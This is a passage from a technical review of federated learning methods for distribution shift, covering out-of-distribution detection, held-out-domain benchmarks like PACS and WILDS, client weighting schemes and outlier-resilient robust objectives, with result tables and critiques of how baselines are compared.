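The experiments used ten clients, all of which took part in every round, and were run from three random starts. Severe, moderate and mild skew are Dirichlet splits with parameters of 0.1, 0.5 and 5. Shifted accuracy in the main results is accuracy on brightened images, and brightening is a mild corruption. TinyImageNet contains small photographs in 200 classes. The last column divides the gain in clean accuracy by the gain in shifted accuracy.

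| Data and skew | Clean, FedAvg → FOOGD | Brightened, FedAvg → FOOGD | Clean gain / shifted gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, severe | 68.03% → 75.09% | 65.44% → 73.71% | 85% |
| CIFAR-10, moderate | 86.59% → 88.36% | 83.72% → 87.26% | 50% |
| CIFAR-10, mild | 86.50% → 88.90% | 85.08% → 88.25% | 76% |
| CIFAR-100, severe | 51.67% → 53.84% | 47.54% → 51.69% | 52% |
| CIFAR-100, moderate | 58.28% → 61.82% | 54.62% → 59.91% | 67% |
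| CIFAR-100, mild | 61.40% → 64.96% | 56.72% → 64.18% | 48% |
| TinyImageNet | 29.51% → 47.87% | 15.18% → 31.16% | 115% |

Clean accuracy rose in every row. If each added point of clean accuracy also adds about one point on brightened images, roughly half or more of the gain on brightened images comes from a better classifier, and the rest is extra robustness. The extra robustness is clearest on CIFAR-100 under mild skew, where brightening the images lowered FedAvg's accuracy by 4.7 points and FOOGD's by only 0.8.

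Brightness is only one of 19 corruptions that researchers apply to these datasets, and most of the others are harder. *FedSDWC* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lists the accuracy of both methods on each corruption under severe skew. On CIFAR-10, FOOGD raises the average across corruptions from 52.6% to 59.0%. This gain of 6.4 points is smaller than the 7.1-point gain on clean images, so there is no sign of extra robustness. The gains range from 2.7 points on frosted-glass blur to 9.8 on motion blur. On CIFAR-100, the average rises by 6.2 points, from 33.2% to 39.4%, while clean accuracy rises by only 2.2 points. FOOGD's extra robustness therefore depends on the dataset, and results on brightness alone are misleading for both datasets.

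The gain in clean accuracy under severe skew does not require modeling the data's density. Liao and colleagues also tested a federated version of LogitNorm, which fixes the length of the logit vector during training. On CIFAR-10 it reached 75.24% accuracy on clean images, matching FOOGD, and 71.77% on brightened ones. It had almost no effect on CIFAR-100.

FOOGD can also build on FedRoD, which gives each client a personal classifier alongside the shared one. On CIFAR-10 under severe skew, FedRoD's clean accuracy is 91.15%, compared with 68.03% for FedAvg. The gap is largely due to each client's test images having the same class mix as its training images, which a personal classifier can exploit. Adding FOOGD to FedRoD raised accuracy by 2.4 points on clean images and 2.8 points on brightened images.

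### A better detector on the same classifier

In one ablation, Liao and colleagues separated detection from classification by freezing the finished FedAvg model and training only the score model on its features. The table compares this version with others. AUROC measures how well each version distinguishes familiar images from photographs of scenes.

| Version | CIFAR-10, severe: clean / brightened | AUROC | CIFAR-100, mild: clean / brightened | AUROC |
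|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 68.03% / 65.44% | 58.05% | 61.40% / 56.72% | 70.59% |
| Score model on frozen features | 68.03% / 65.44% | 88.49% | 61.40% / 56.72% | 77.05% |
| FOOGD without the Stein penalty | 73.15% / 70.79% | 91.47% | 62.12% / 57.16% | 82.84% |
| FOOGD without its density-fitting method | 74.70% / 73.35% | 88.88% | 64.03% / 62.19% | 83.16% |
| Full FOOGD | 75.09% / 73.71% | 91.21% | 64.96% / 64.18% | 84.03% |

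This version keeps FedAvg's classifier frozen and replaces its poor detector, the maximum softmax probability, with a good one. On CIFAR-10, this raised AUROC from 58.05% to 88.49%, which is 92% of the full method's improvement. Clean and shifted accuracy did not change, so a large gain in AUROC is no evidence that a model classifies unfamiliar images better. On CIFAR-100 under mild skew, the frozen version achieved only about half of the full method's improvement in AUROC, so better features matter more for detection there.

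Comparing the full method with the version without the Stein penalty gives the combined effect of the penalty and the augmentation. Averaged over all six CIFAR settings, they add 1.6 points of accuracy on clean images and 3.6 points on brightened images. The gain on brightened images was larger than the clean gain in every setting, which is the best evidence that part of FOOGD improves robustness specifically, rather than accuracy in general.

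The paper's description of these ablations does not match its reported results. It says the model cannot detect unknown classes without the density-fitting method, but the AUROC without it is 88.88% on CIFAR-10, slightly above that of the frozen version. It also says that the score model alone improves detection only slightly, and an appendix says that it fails, despite the 30-point rise. The Stein penalty needs a score model, but the paper does not explain where the score comes from in the version without density fitting.

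The published algorithm also does not explain most of the 7.1-point gain in clean accuracy. Without the Stein penalty, it trains the classifier on the ordinary loss alone and keeps the feature extractor fixed while fitting the score model, so it should match FedAvg apart from random variation. But its clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 under severe skew is 5.1 points higher than FedAvg's, and the standard deviation across repeated FedAvg runs is 1.2 points. The cause is unclear. In the code, the score model's loss may change the features, or the training settings may differ.

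### A new drawing style, and augmentation by itself

PACS contains photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same seven kinds of object. Liao and colleagues gave each of three clients a different style and tested the global model on the fourth.

| Held-out style | FedAvg | FedAvg + FOOGD | FedRoD | FedRoD + FOOGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Art painting | 97.21% | 97.46% | 93.45% | 97.85% |
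| Cartoon | 62.58% | 89.32% | 88.85% | 92.31% |
| Photo | 91.00% | 91.48% | 89.34% | 93.01% |
| Sketch | 35.28% | 41.40% | 29.95% | 50.95% |
| Average | 71.52% | 79.92% | 75.39% | 83.53% |

On PACS, the Cartoon style accounts for 80% of FOOGD's gain over FedAvg, and the average gain on the other three styles is 2.3 points. FedAvg may have done unusually badly on Cartoon, since four of the five other methods without FOOGD reached between 75.7% and 90.7%. When FOOGD is added to FedRoD instead, most of the gain comes from Sketch. The PACS results have no error margins, and FedAvg's accuracy on PACS varies widely between papers.

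Fourier augmentation may explain much of the gain, because drawing styles differ largely in colour and texture, which the augmentation alters. Training FedAvg on the augmented images without a score model or Stein penalty would test this, but Liao and colleagues do not include that control.

*Robust Asymmetric Heterogeneous Federated Learning with Corrupted Clients* (2025) comes closer to isolating the effect of augmentation. In its experiments, four clients with different network designs each hold 10,000 randomly chosen CIFAR-10 images. The clients exchange predictions on public images rather than model parameters. The table shows average accuracy when all the training images are clean.

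| Training | Clean | Corrupted |
|---|---|---|
| Each client alone | 77.98% | 63.38% |
| Clients learn from all others | 78.61% | 63.45% |
| Clients learn only from more accurate ones | 81.23% | 65.93% |
| The same, plus augmentation | 82.92% | 75.84% |
| The same, plus a further loss on features | 84.40% | 77.43% |

Augmentation raised accuracy by 9.9 points on corrupted images and 1.7 points on clean ones, so it mainly improves robustness. It combines random image transformations with a penalty for giving different predictions on different versions of an image, and it does not look for unusual samples. Selecting which clients to learn from raised both accuracies by about 2.5 points, so it improves the model in general.

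When half of the training images were corrupted, augmentation added only 2.1 points on corrupted test images and 1.0 on clean ones. Presumably, training on real examples of the corruptions had already given the clients much of the benefit of augmentation.

Augmentation slows training on phones and other small devices. Bekdache and Shanbhag (2025), in *DART*, measured training times on a small computer and found that robust federated methods took 1.9 to 21.5 times as long as FedAvg. They move augmentation to the server, which trains the averaged model on augmented public images without labels. One part of the loss rewards consistent predictions across different versions of an image, and another keeps predictions close to those of the original model. They describe clean accuracy as similar afterwards. They also prove an upper limit on clean error, but the limit includes a penalty for the difference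 between the public images and the clients' own, so it allows some loss of clean accuracy.

### FedSDWC and the choice of baseline

FedSDWC divides an image's features into a part that should stay the same across domains, such as an animal's shape, and a part that varies, such as the background. It keeps the varying part, which many earlier methods discard, because Huang and colleagues argue that the division is never perfect and that this part still contains useful information. To limit the varying part's influence, the model adds random noise to it and penalises any resulting change in the prediction. FedSDWC also uses Fourier augmentation and FedAvg's usual aggregation weights. Like FOOGD, it changes the features and does not weight samples or clients by how unusual they are.

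On CIFAR-10 under severe skew, FedSDWC reached 94.37% on clean images and an average of 86.1% over the 19 corruptions, compared with 68.03% and 52.6% for FedAvg. Most of this gap probably comes from personalisation. FedSDWC's clean accuracy rises as the skew increases, from 91.15% to 92.05% to 94.37%. FedRoD's rises too, but FedAvg's falls sharply under severe skew. This suggests that FedSDWC also exploits each client's class mix.

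The comparison between FedSDWC and FOOGD has a similar problem because Huang and colleagues use the version of FOOGD built on FedAvg, which reached 75.09%, and leave out the one built on FedRoD. The FedRoD version reached 93.51% on clean images and 92.74% on brightened ones, each only about a point below FedSDWC. On PACS, it has a higher average than FedSDWC (83.53% against 82.57%) and does much better on sketches (50.95% against 42.24%).

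Huang and colleagues also leave FOOGD out of their TinyImageNet results, where FedSDWC reached 41.40% accuracy on clean images and 19.81% on brightened ones. Liao and colleagues had already reported 47.87% and 31.16% for FOOGD, and the two papers give identical figures for FedAvg. Huang and colleagues' claim to the best results on all three image datasets therefore doesn't hold for TinyImageNet.

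Under mild skew, where personalisation matters less, FedSDWC raised accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images by 4.7 points and on brightened ones by 6.7. On CIFAR-100, the gains were 2.2 and 10.1 points. However, FedSDWC was more accurate on brightened CIFAR-100 images (66.82%) than on the originals (63.64%). Brightening should not make images easier to recognise, so the difference may partly reflect the test procedure.

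Huang and colleagues also prove an error bound for new data, but it covers only inputs that can occur both at the clients and in deployment. Importance weighting has the same coverage condition, and images from scanner D may not meet it.

### A signal inside a pretrained model

*FOCoOp* (Liao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) applies a shift signal to CLIP, a large model that matches images with text. The clients leave CLIP unchanged and train only "prompts", lists of numbers that replace the words describing each class. FOCoOp adds 100 prompts for things that belong to none of the classes. Training pushes each image to match its class prompt much better than any of these outlier prompts.

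An outlier prompt at one client may describe a class that exists at another, so the server uses outlier prompts that closely resemble class prompts to adjust the class prompts. It sends the least similar outlier prompts back to the clients as outliers. This addresses a weakness in FOSTER, which teaches a client to treat other clients' classes as unfamiliar.

The fairest comparison is with PromptFolio, which also combines shared and personal prompts but has no outlier prompts. On CIFAR-100 under severe skew, FOCoOp reached 82.42% accuracy on clean images and 78.52% on brightened ones, compared with 80.07% and 76.89% for PromptFolio. Its detection AUROC was 86.98%, compared with 77.95%. Under moderate and mild skew, the accuracy gain was again slightly larger on clean images than on brightened ones. The outlier prompts improved detection and general accuracy, but there was no sign that they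 made the model more robust to brightness changes.

FOCoOp was only slightly more accurate than plain averaging of prompts on held-out domains. On DomainNet, which contains images in six styles, its average accuracy was 87.68%, compared with 86.72% for plain averaging. CLIP's training data may include many images in these styles, which would leave little room for improvement.

### Clean and shifted gains compared

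The table gives changes in percentage points. Shifted accuracy means accuracy on brightened images, except in the last two rows, which come from the experiment with four network designs and use a random mix of corruptions. "Held" means a change of less than one point. FedATOL is a federated version of a method that trains the classifier to recognise artificial outliers.

| Method | Compared with | Data and skew | Clean change | Shifted change | Clean accuracy |
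|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FOOGD | FedAvg | CIFAR-10, severe | +7.1 | +8.3 | Rose |
| FOOGD | FedAvg | CIFAR-100, mild | +3.6 | +7.5 | Rose |
| FedSDWC | FedAvg | CIFAR-10, mild | +4.7 | +6.7 | Rose |
| FOCoOp | PromptFolio | CIFAR-100, severe | +2.4 | +1.6 | Rose |
| FedATOL | FedAvg | CIFAR-10, severe | −12.1 | −11.0 | Fell |
| FedATOL | FedAvg | CIFAR-10, mild | +2.8 | +3.2 | Rose |
| FOSTER | FedRoD | CIFAR-10, severe | −0.9 | −1.2 | Held |
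| FOSTER | FedRoD | CIFAR-100, mild | −7.5 | −6.5 | Fell |
| Learning only from more accurate clients | Learning from all clients | CIFAR-10, none | +2.6 | +2.5 | Rose |
| Augmentation | The same without it | CIFAR-10, none | +1.7 | +9.9 | Rose |

Clean and shifted accuracy moved in the same direction in every row, and by similar amounts in most. No row shows a gain in shifted accuracy with clean accuracy unchanged, which some rows would show if shift signals improved robustness but not clean accuracy. The largest gain in shifted accuracy relative to the gain in clean accuracy comes from augmentation, which uses no shift signal.

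FedATOL shows that better detection can even come with lower accuracy. Under severe skew on CIFAR-10, its AUROC was 86.22%, versus 58.05% for FedAvg, but it lost 12.1 points of accuracy on clean images and 11.0 on brightened ones.

Learning only from more accurate clients is the closest of these methods to client weighting, since it gives some clients a weight of zero. But it chooses clients by their accuracy on part of a labelled test set, which is much more informative than an OOD score and may make the results optimistic. Methods that derive aggregation weights from unlabelled or local signals often address a different problem. In two examples, the difficulty is in the training data. *FedAgain* (2026) treats a client's loss as a sign of corrupted data and gives such clients less weight, and Fernández-Hernández and colleagues test their weights with skewed or noisy clients.

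A direct test would evaluate FLood's sample weighting on both clean images and the 19 corruptions, with and without augmentation. Augmentation alone can raise accuracy on corrupted images by almost ten points, so a weighting method that is combined with augmentation and compared only with plain FedAvg could appear robust because of the augmentation.

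## Held-out-domain benchmarks: weighted clients against plain averaging

Experiments with held-out domains test a model on data from a source it did not train on, like the fourth hospital's scanner D. A brightened photograph, by contrast, still comes from a source the model trained on. Several held-out-domain experiments also weight domains or clients by a shift signal, so they test more directly than image corruptions whether such weights prepare a model for unfamiliar sources.

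Bai and colleagues ran the broadest comparison, with 14 methods, seven datasets and 100 clients. Earlier tests gave each client its own domain, so a dataset with four domains, with one held out, could have only three training clients.

### A benchmark with 100 clients

A setting called λ controls how much the clients differ. Suppose domain d has n_d images and the procedure assigns it to C_d of the C clients. Each of those clients receives

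λ n_d / C + (1 − λ) n_d / C_d

images from the domain, and every other client receives only λ n_d / C. For example, let two clients divide 600 images from scanner A and 400 from scanner B. At λ = 1, each gets 300 from A and 200 from B. At λ = 0, one client gets everything from A and the other everything from B. At λ = 0.1, the first gets 570 from A and 20 from B, and the second gets 30 and 380.

Bai and colleagues use a separate set of validation domains to tune each method and decide when to stop training. To measure how much a new domain lowers performance, they train ERM on pooled data twice, once without the test domains and once with 80% of their images, and compare the two models on the remaining 20%. On IWildCam, a collection of wildlife photographs from automatic cameras, the model trained without the test cameras reached only 45% of the other's score. The ratio was 96% on PACS, 97%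 on Camelyon17 and 100% on FEMNIST, a set of handwritten characters from thousands of writers. FEMNIST is a useful control because new writers did not lower the model's score.

Plain FedAvg was hard to beat on new domains. At λ = 0, it had the best score on PACS, IWildCam and Camelyon17, and it trailed the leader by 0.1 points on Py150, a code-completion task. Bai and colleagues note that ERM was also a strong baseline in WILDS and in DomainBed, a 2020 benchmark for methods that train on pooled data. Most of the pooled-data methods they adapted did worse when the data was split among 100 clients. Fish, which is designed to align the training steps of different domains, fell from 93.6% on pooled PACS data to 34.5% at λ = 0.1, while FedAvg reached 95.5% at the same λ.

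### Agnostic weights help when groups recur

The benchmark tests weighting with agnostic federated learning, which trains for the worst mixture of its sources. Bai and colleagues changed the method in two ways. They weight domains instead of clients, so each client has to know which domain every image comes from, and they have clients take many training steps between averages. The method still uses the loss as its shift signal. The table gives scores in percent at λ = 0.

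| Dataset | Training domains | Test domains | FedAvg | Agnostic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 2 | Same groups | 44.6 | 82.8 |
| CivilComments | 16 | Same groups | 32.5 | 43.5 |
| PACS | 2 | New style | 95.4 | 91.1 |
| Camelyon17 | 3 | New hospital | 94.8 | 93.2 |
| FEMNIST | 2,586 | New writers | 83.4 | 58.4 |
| IWildCam | 243 | New cameras | 19.6 | 3.4 |
| Py150 | 5,477 | New code repositories | 64.1 | 46.7 |

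The benchmarks use different scores. IWildCam uses macro F1, which averages over species so that a rare animal counts as much as a common one. Py150 uses accuracy on the names of classes and methods in the code. For CelebA and CivilComments, Bai and colleagues label the scores only "test accuracy", but they are almost certainly worst-group accuracy. FedProx, another federated method, scored 0.0% on CelebA in all three runs. An average accuracy of zero would mean getting every person's hair colour wrong, whereas a model that never answers "blond" has a worst-group accuracy of zero. ERM's 54.1% on pooled CivilComments data is also close to the worst-group figure of 56.0% in WILDS. The gains on these two datasets are therefore probably gains for the worst group, and they give no evidence about clean accuracy.

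Part of the CelebA gain comes from client drift. The agnostic method led FedAvg by 20.5 points at λ = 1, where all clients have the same mix of domains, and by 38.2 points at λ = 0, mainly because FedAvg did worse. SCAFFOLD, which corrects drift without weighting domains, reached 80.0% at λ = 0, only 2.8 points below the agnostic method. CivilComments is better evidence that the weights themselves help, because SCAFFOLD barely improved on FedAvg while the agnostic method gained 11 points.

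Bai and colleagues state that FedDG was the only method to beat FedAvg on CelebA in the federated setting. But in their table for λ = 0, five of the seven methods compared with FedAvg beat it, and FedDG did so by the smallest margin.

The agnostic method scored below FedAvg on all five datasets with new test domains. Federated training is not the only reason, because Group DRO, a similar method for pooled data, also scored below ERM, by 13.2 points on IWildCam and 17.0 on Py150. But some of the deficit must come from how the federated version trains. On FEMNIST, the agnostic method lost 25 points, while Group DRO on pooled data lost only 1.3. Unfamiliar domains can't fully explain the 25-point loss, because ERM did no worse on new FEMNIST writers.

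The number of domains may matter too. The drops were 4.3 points on PACS and 1.6 on Camelyon17, which have two or three training domains, and 16 to 25 points on the datasets with hundreds or thousands. With that many domains, each has few images and a noisy average loss, so the maximum can depend on a few unusual domains.

### Weights from the generalisation gap

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Federated Domain Generalization with Generalization Adjustment*, designed aggregation weights specifically for unseen domains. Their method, GA, starts from equal client weights and adjusts them in every round, using each client's generalisation gap:

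G_i = (loss of the global model on client i's data) − (loss of client i's own model from the previous round)

The server then updates the weights,

a_i ← a_i + d_r (G_i − Ḡ) / max_j (G_j − Ḡ)

where Ḡ is the average gap. It replaces negative weights with zero and rescales the rest to sum to one. The step size d_r starts at 0.05 and falls steadily towards zero.

Suppose three clients with equal weights have gaps of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.2. The average gap is 0.3, and the new weights are 0.383, 0.308 and 0.308. Gaps of 0.201, 0.200 and 0.200 would produce the same weights, because the formula divides each gap's deviation from the average by the largest deviation. Zhang and colleagues report that a fixed step size can make the weights unstable late in training, when the gaps have shrunk.

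The gap is a more selective signal than the loss. A client whose images are hard for every model has a high loss but not necessarily a large gap, so GA does not necessarily give it more weight. But a local model that has memorised wrong labels would still produce a large gap, because the global model predicts different labels.

The theory behind GA is weaker than the method's results. Zhang and colleagues prove an error bound for an unseen domain, but it contains the distance from each client to that domain, which nobody can measure during training. Instead of minimising this distance, they make the clients' gaps equal. This is only an approximation, because the gaps, like an OOD score, contain no information about deployment. In their introduction, they also describe the best weights as inversely proportional to the gaps, but the algorithm gives more weight to clients with large gaps.

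The experiments hold out each domain in turn and use the others as clients. OfficeHome contains pictures of everyday objects in four styles, and TerraInc contains wildlife photographs from four camera locations. One ablation sets the step size to zero, so the clients' weights stay equal.

| Aggregation weights | PACS | OfficeHome | TerraInc | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the data (FedAvg) | 82.26% | 64.12% | 42.92% | 63.10% |
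| Equal | 82.44% | 64.56% | 44.38% | 63.79% |
| GA | 83.64% | 65.27% | 46.28% | 65.06% |

About a third of GA's average gain on PACS comes from no longer favouring large clients, which requires no signal. The gap signal adds the remaining 1.3 points. The experiments with FLood and FedLBW lack a control that separates these two effects.

On average over the three datasets, GA also improved every other method Zhang and colleagues combined it with. Fourier augmentation reached 83.20% on PACS by itself and 84.25% with GA, so the two are at least partly complementary. On DomainNet, GA raised FedAvg's average from 57.29% to 60.24%.

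The effect on a single new domain is harder to predict. On PACS, GA raised test accuracy by 4.0 points on art paintings and lowered it by 1.2 points on cartoons. On DomainNet, it raised accuracy by 6.0 points on sketches and lowered it by 1.5 points on photographs. These figures are averages of three runs, without error margins.

### Weights from data influence

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Federated Domain Generalization Through Dynamical Weights Calculated from Data Influences*, use a different signal. An influence function estimates how a model would change if one training example counted slightly more. For an example z, the estimated change in the parameters is

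−H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z)

where ∇ℓ(z) is the gradient of the example's loss and H describes how the client's total loss curves around its current parameters. Each client averages this quantity over its data. It then multiplies the result by g, the previous global model's average gradient on a random subset of the same data:

ξ_k = −gᵀ H⁻¹ [(1 / N_k) Σ_i ∇ℓ(z_i)]

The score is meant to measure how much a client's data improves the global model. But the expression in square brackets is the gradient of the client's own training loss, which is zero at the minimum of that loss. Zhou and colleagues derive the influence formula for a model at exactly this minimum, where every client's score would be zero. Real training stops before reaching the minimum, so the score depends partly on how far the model is from each client's minimum.

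The server combines the influence score with a second signal. For n clients, a client's weight is proportional to

[1/n + 2^(−α) (ξ′_k − 1/n)] + [1/n + 2^(−β) (e^(−φ′_k) − 1/n)]

where ξ′_k is the client's share of the total influence and φ′_k its share of the total training loss. The second bracket favours clients with low loss, the opposite of what agnostic federated learning does. Large values of α and β make the weights nearly equal.

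On PACS, the gain over FedAvg was largest when training data was scarce.

| Share of source data used for training | FedAvg | With influence weights | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22.5% | 73.37% | 77.10% | 3.73 points |
| 45% | 78.59% | 80.52% | 1.93 points |
| 90% | 82.47% | 83.56% | 1.09 points |

Influence weights gained an average of 2.25 points on PACS across the three amounts of data, compared with 0.94 for GA. Influence weights also outperformed GA on OfficeHome and on Office-31, a collection of office objects. The results include no comparison with equal client weights, even though the formula pulls the weights toward equality.

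Some of the results look noisy. With influence weights, accuracy on held-out photographs was 94.05% when clients trained on 22.5% of the data but 92.67% when they trained on twice as much. Zhou and colleagues also varied α from 0 to 50, and accuracy on PACS rose and then fell, staying between 77.1% and 79.2%. At α = 10, the formula already shrinks differences in influence by a factor of about 1,000, so larger values should barely change the weights unless the influence shares are enormous.

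### Results from 2025 and 2026

Later papers report higher accuracy on PACS, but most of their gains come from changes other than client weighting. *Federated Domain Generalization with Latent Space Inversion* (Palakkadavath, Le and colleagues, 2025) reports 88.21% with ResNet-50, a larger network than the ResNet-18 Zhang and colleagues used. Its method generates artificial features that resemble each client's and trains a translator to convert features from one client's domain to another's. Clients then learn to produce features that change little under translation.

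The method also weights individual parameters. A client's value for a parameter counts for more in the average if a small change in that parameter strongly affects the size of the client's outputs. These weights alone raised accuracy on PACS from 86.81% to 87.01%, while the translator alone raised it to 87.86%. The margin of error for the full method is 0.2 points, as large as the gain from the weights.

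This is one of the few held-out-domain experiments that also measured accuracy on the clients' own data. The parameter weights changed that accuracy by an average of 0.06 points on PACS and 0.6 points on OfficeHome. They raised accuracy on the held-out domains by 0.20 and 0.15 points respectively, so accuracy stayed almost the same on both kinds of data.

Ren, Gan and Yu repeated the comparison between FedAvg and GA in *FedUDG* (2026). With three labelled PACS clients, FedAvg reached 82.15% accuracy and GA reached 83.70%, a gain of 1.55 points, close to the original 1.38. When they split the same data among twelve clients, GA's accuracy fell to 80.69%. They did not publish FedAvg's accuracy with twelve clients, so it is unclear whether GA kept its lead.

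Their own method reached 86.57% accuracy with three labelled clients and six unlabelled ones. A slowly changing copy of the model predicts labels for the unlabelled images. An image counts towards the classification loss only if two classifiers predict the same class with at least 80% confidence and similar probabilities. In effect, these checks are a shift signal that gives doubtful images zero weight in that loss, although the images still help to train the features. Replacing the checks with a single confidence threshold lowered accuracy to 85.13%, and removing the unlabelled clients lowered it to 83.13%.

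Most of the improvement therefore came from extra data, and that data weakens the test. The unlabelled clients hold images from DomainNet, which, like PACS, contains photographs, paintings and sketches of the same kinds of object. When PACS sketches are the held-out domain, the model still trains on DomainNet sketches. A hospital could benefit in the same way from unlabelled scans made on a scanner similar to its own, but the result does not show how the model would handle a scanner unlike any in the training data.

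### Why PACS scores do not line up

Published results for FedAvg on PACS range from about 71% to 95%. The table gives averages over the four held-out styles, except in the last row.

| Source of the figure | Set-up | FedAvg |
|---|---|---|
| Liao and colleagues | Three clients, one style each | 71.5% |
| Zhou and colleagues | ResNet-18, 22.5% of source data | 73.4% |
| Ren and colleagues | ResNet-18, three labelled clients | 82.2% |
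| Zhang and colleagues | ResNet-18, three clients | 82.3% |
| Palakkadavath and colleagues, comparison table | ResNet-50, three clients | 82.3% |
| Bai and colleagues | ResNet-50, 100 clients, one test style | 95.4% |

The highest figure, from Bai and colleagues, comes from an easier test. They train on cartoons and sketches and validate on art paintings, which leaves only photographs for testing, although they call the test style "Painting". In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, FedAvg reached 92.8% on photographs and between 77% and 81% on the other three styles, so the choice of test style probably explains most of the difference.

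Even within one paper, the baseline can be misleading. Palakkadavath and colleagues report 82.30% accuracy for FedAvg, but their training without the translator or the parameter weights reached 86.81%. Other differences in training therefore account for 4.5 of the 5.9 points between FedAvg and their full method. They also reran gPerXAN, a rival method, with its original code and got 80.72%, compared with its published accuracy of 87.94%.

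The same method also scores differently from paper to paper on other datasets. Zhou and colleagues say they follow the training settings of Zhang and colleagues, but their FedAvg reaches 55.1% on OfficeHome, compared with 64.1% in the 2023 experiments by Zhang and colleagues. Zhou and colleagues' influence weights raise their score to 56.4%, still far below the earlier unweighted result. On Camelyon17, ERM on pooled data scored 70.3% on the new hospital in WILDS and 90.3% in the benchmark by Bai and colleagues. A gain of one or two points is therefore weak evidence unless the same researchers ran both methods with the same code, data split and starting network.

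### What the pretrained network already knows

The starting network matters because most of these experiments don't train from scratch. ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 usually come pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, so a domain absent from every client can still resemble the pretraining data. This may be one reason why photographs are the easiest held-out style in PACS.

Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2025) examined this effect on pooled data in *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* They used CLIP to measure how closely each DomainBed test image matched the name of its class before any further training, then split the images into well-matched and poorly matched sets. Recent methods did very well on the well-matched images, but every method they tested struggled on the poorly matched ones.

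An average over both parts can hide this. Suppose 90% of test images match well, and the model correctly classifies 96% of those and 40% of the rest, for an average of 90.4%. A method that raises accuracy on the poorly matched images to 50% would improve the average by only one point, and a stronger pretrained network could gain as much by doing slightly better on the well-matched images. Medical scans differ greatly from web photographs, so accuracy on the poorly matched part may better predict accuracy on scanner D. None of the federated experiments above reports the two parts separately.

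### When the gain is smaller than the test bench's errors

Many of the differences between aggregation methods are about one percentage point. Gwardys, Wojciechowski and colleagues (2026) warn in *Conflict, Feasibility, Faithfulness, Displacement* that several faults in a federated test bench can have larger effects. For instance, simulated clients may return their models in a different order each time, which changes the average because computers round after every addition. Software versions can also change between runs.

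One fault was that their program discarded each client's last incomplete batch and used the same image order in every round, so it never used 20.7% of the training images in a collection of pet photographs. Including those images raised FedAvg's accuracy by 6.13 points and reduced the gain from UPGrad, the aggregation method under test, from 0.52 points to 0.07.

UPGrad adjusts each client's update so that it does not oppose any other client's, then averages the results. On CIFAR-10 with label skew, it raised accuracy by 0.78 points and beat FedAvg from 14 of 15 random starts. When half the clients took part in each round, the gain was 0.04 points.

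Gwardys and colleagues then tested two simpler changes, keeping the size of each server step the same. Weighting all clients equally matched UPGrad's gain on CIFAR-10 and exceeded its original gain on the pet photographs. Rotating the average update by the same angle as UPGrad, but in a random direction, did neither. UPGrad tends to shift weight towards small clients, so part of its benefit may come from that shift rather than from resolving conflicts.

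These experiments had no held-out domains, so the size of the effects may not carry over to PACS. Equal weights can still serve as a control there, but GA is the only weighting method discussed here whose designers compared it with equal weights on held-out domains. GA's advantage on PACS was 1.2 points, less than the 1.8-point standard deviation across three runs of FedAvg on PACS in the benchmark by Bai and colleagues.

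## Contaminated clients: rare domains, wrong labels and poisoned data

GA, the weighting method that beat equal client weights on held-out domains, gives more weight to clients that the global model fits badly. Its experiments used clean data. In a real network, the global model may also fit a client badly because the client's labels are wrong or because the client is trying to damage the model.

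Methods differ in how they treat such a client. Agnostic federated learning and Wasserstein-robust methods optimize for the worst case, which gives high-loss data more influence. Outlier-resistant methods reduce its influence or remove it. FLood does both, giving more weight to unusual samples but less to unusual clients.

### One unusual client, two explanations

Suppose ten hospitals hold equal amounts of data, and the model gives the same tumour probability to every scan with a certain faint shadow. Nine hospitals label all of these scans healthy, while the tenth labels 40% of them as tumours. The tenth hospital may have a new scanner, on which 40% of these shadows are tumours, while on the old scanners they are harmless artefacts. Or it may have an old scanner and have labelled 40% of these scans wrongly.

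If the tenth client has aggregation weight a, the best-fitting model for the weighted data predicts a tumour probability of 0.4a. The table shows the squared difference between this prediction and the true tumour rate, averaged over deployment. In the new-scanner case, half of the deployment scans come from that scanner.

| Weight of the tenth client | Predicted probability | Error if it has a new scanner | Error if its labels are wrong |
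|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (excluded) | 0 | 0.080 | 0 |
| 0.1 (FedAvg) | 0.04 | 0.066 | 0.002 |
| 0.5 (upweighted) | 0.20 | 0.040 | 0.040 |

Upweighting the tenth client is the best of the three choices if it has a new scanner and the worst if its labels are wrong. Its loss and update are the same in both cases, so the server can't use any score computed from them to tell which choice is right. If the estimated chance of a new scanner is between 10% and 60%, the best choice is to leave the weight at 0.1. Agnostic federated learning would give this client all the weight, because its mixed labels keep its loss higher than the other clients' losses.

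Even for a new scanner, upweighting the client outperforms FedAvg here only if that scanner supplies more than 30% of deployment scans. A more flexible model might recognise the scanner from the rest of the image and learn a separate probability for it. Upweighting would then matter less, but excluding the client would still remove the only training examples from that scanner.

### Adding prior knowledge to a robust objective

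Wang, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Federated Learning with Outlier Resilience*, try to protect against shifted data without learning from outliers. An ordinary Wasserstein ball handles outliers poorly because the Wasserstein distance depends on how far each outlier must move to become normal. If 10% of the samples are outliers and each must move 50 units, the training data is 5 units from the clean data. A ball around the training data that is large enough to contain the clean data then also contains many implausible distributions.

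Their unbalanced Wasserstein distance allows reweighting before any movement:

UW(P ‖ P̂) = min over P̄ of { W(P, P̄) + β KL(P̄ ‖ P̂) }

P̂ is the training data, P̄ is a reweighted version of it, and W measures the work needed to move P̄ to P. The KL divergence measures how strongly P̄ reweights P̂, and β scales this term. Removing a share ε of the samples adds a penalty of −β ln(1 − ε), which is 0.105β for 10%, however far away the outliers are. A small ball can therefore contain the clean distribution.

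The same ball also contains distributions with more outliers than the training data, and training for the worst case would favour them. Wang and colleagues therefore subtract an outlier function h from the loss. If no sample moves, each one has a weight proportional to

exp[(loss − h) / (ρβ)]

where ρ is the price of distance in the objective. With ρβ = 1 and h = 0, a sample with a loss of 3 gets about 20 times the weight of one with a loss of 0. If h is 4 for that sample, its weight falls to 0.37. Without h, the method would therefore give suspicious samples more weight. The aggregation weights, meanwhile, follow the worst mixture of clients, as in agnostic federated learning.

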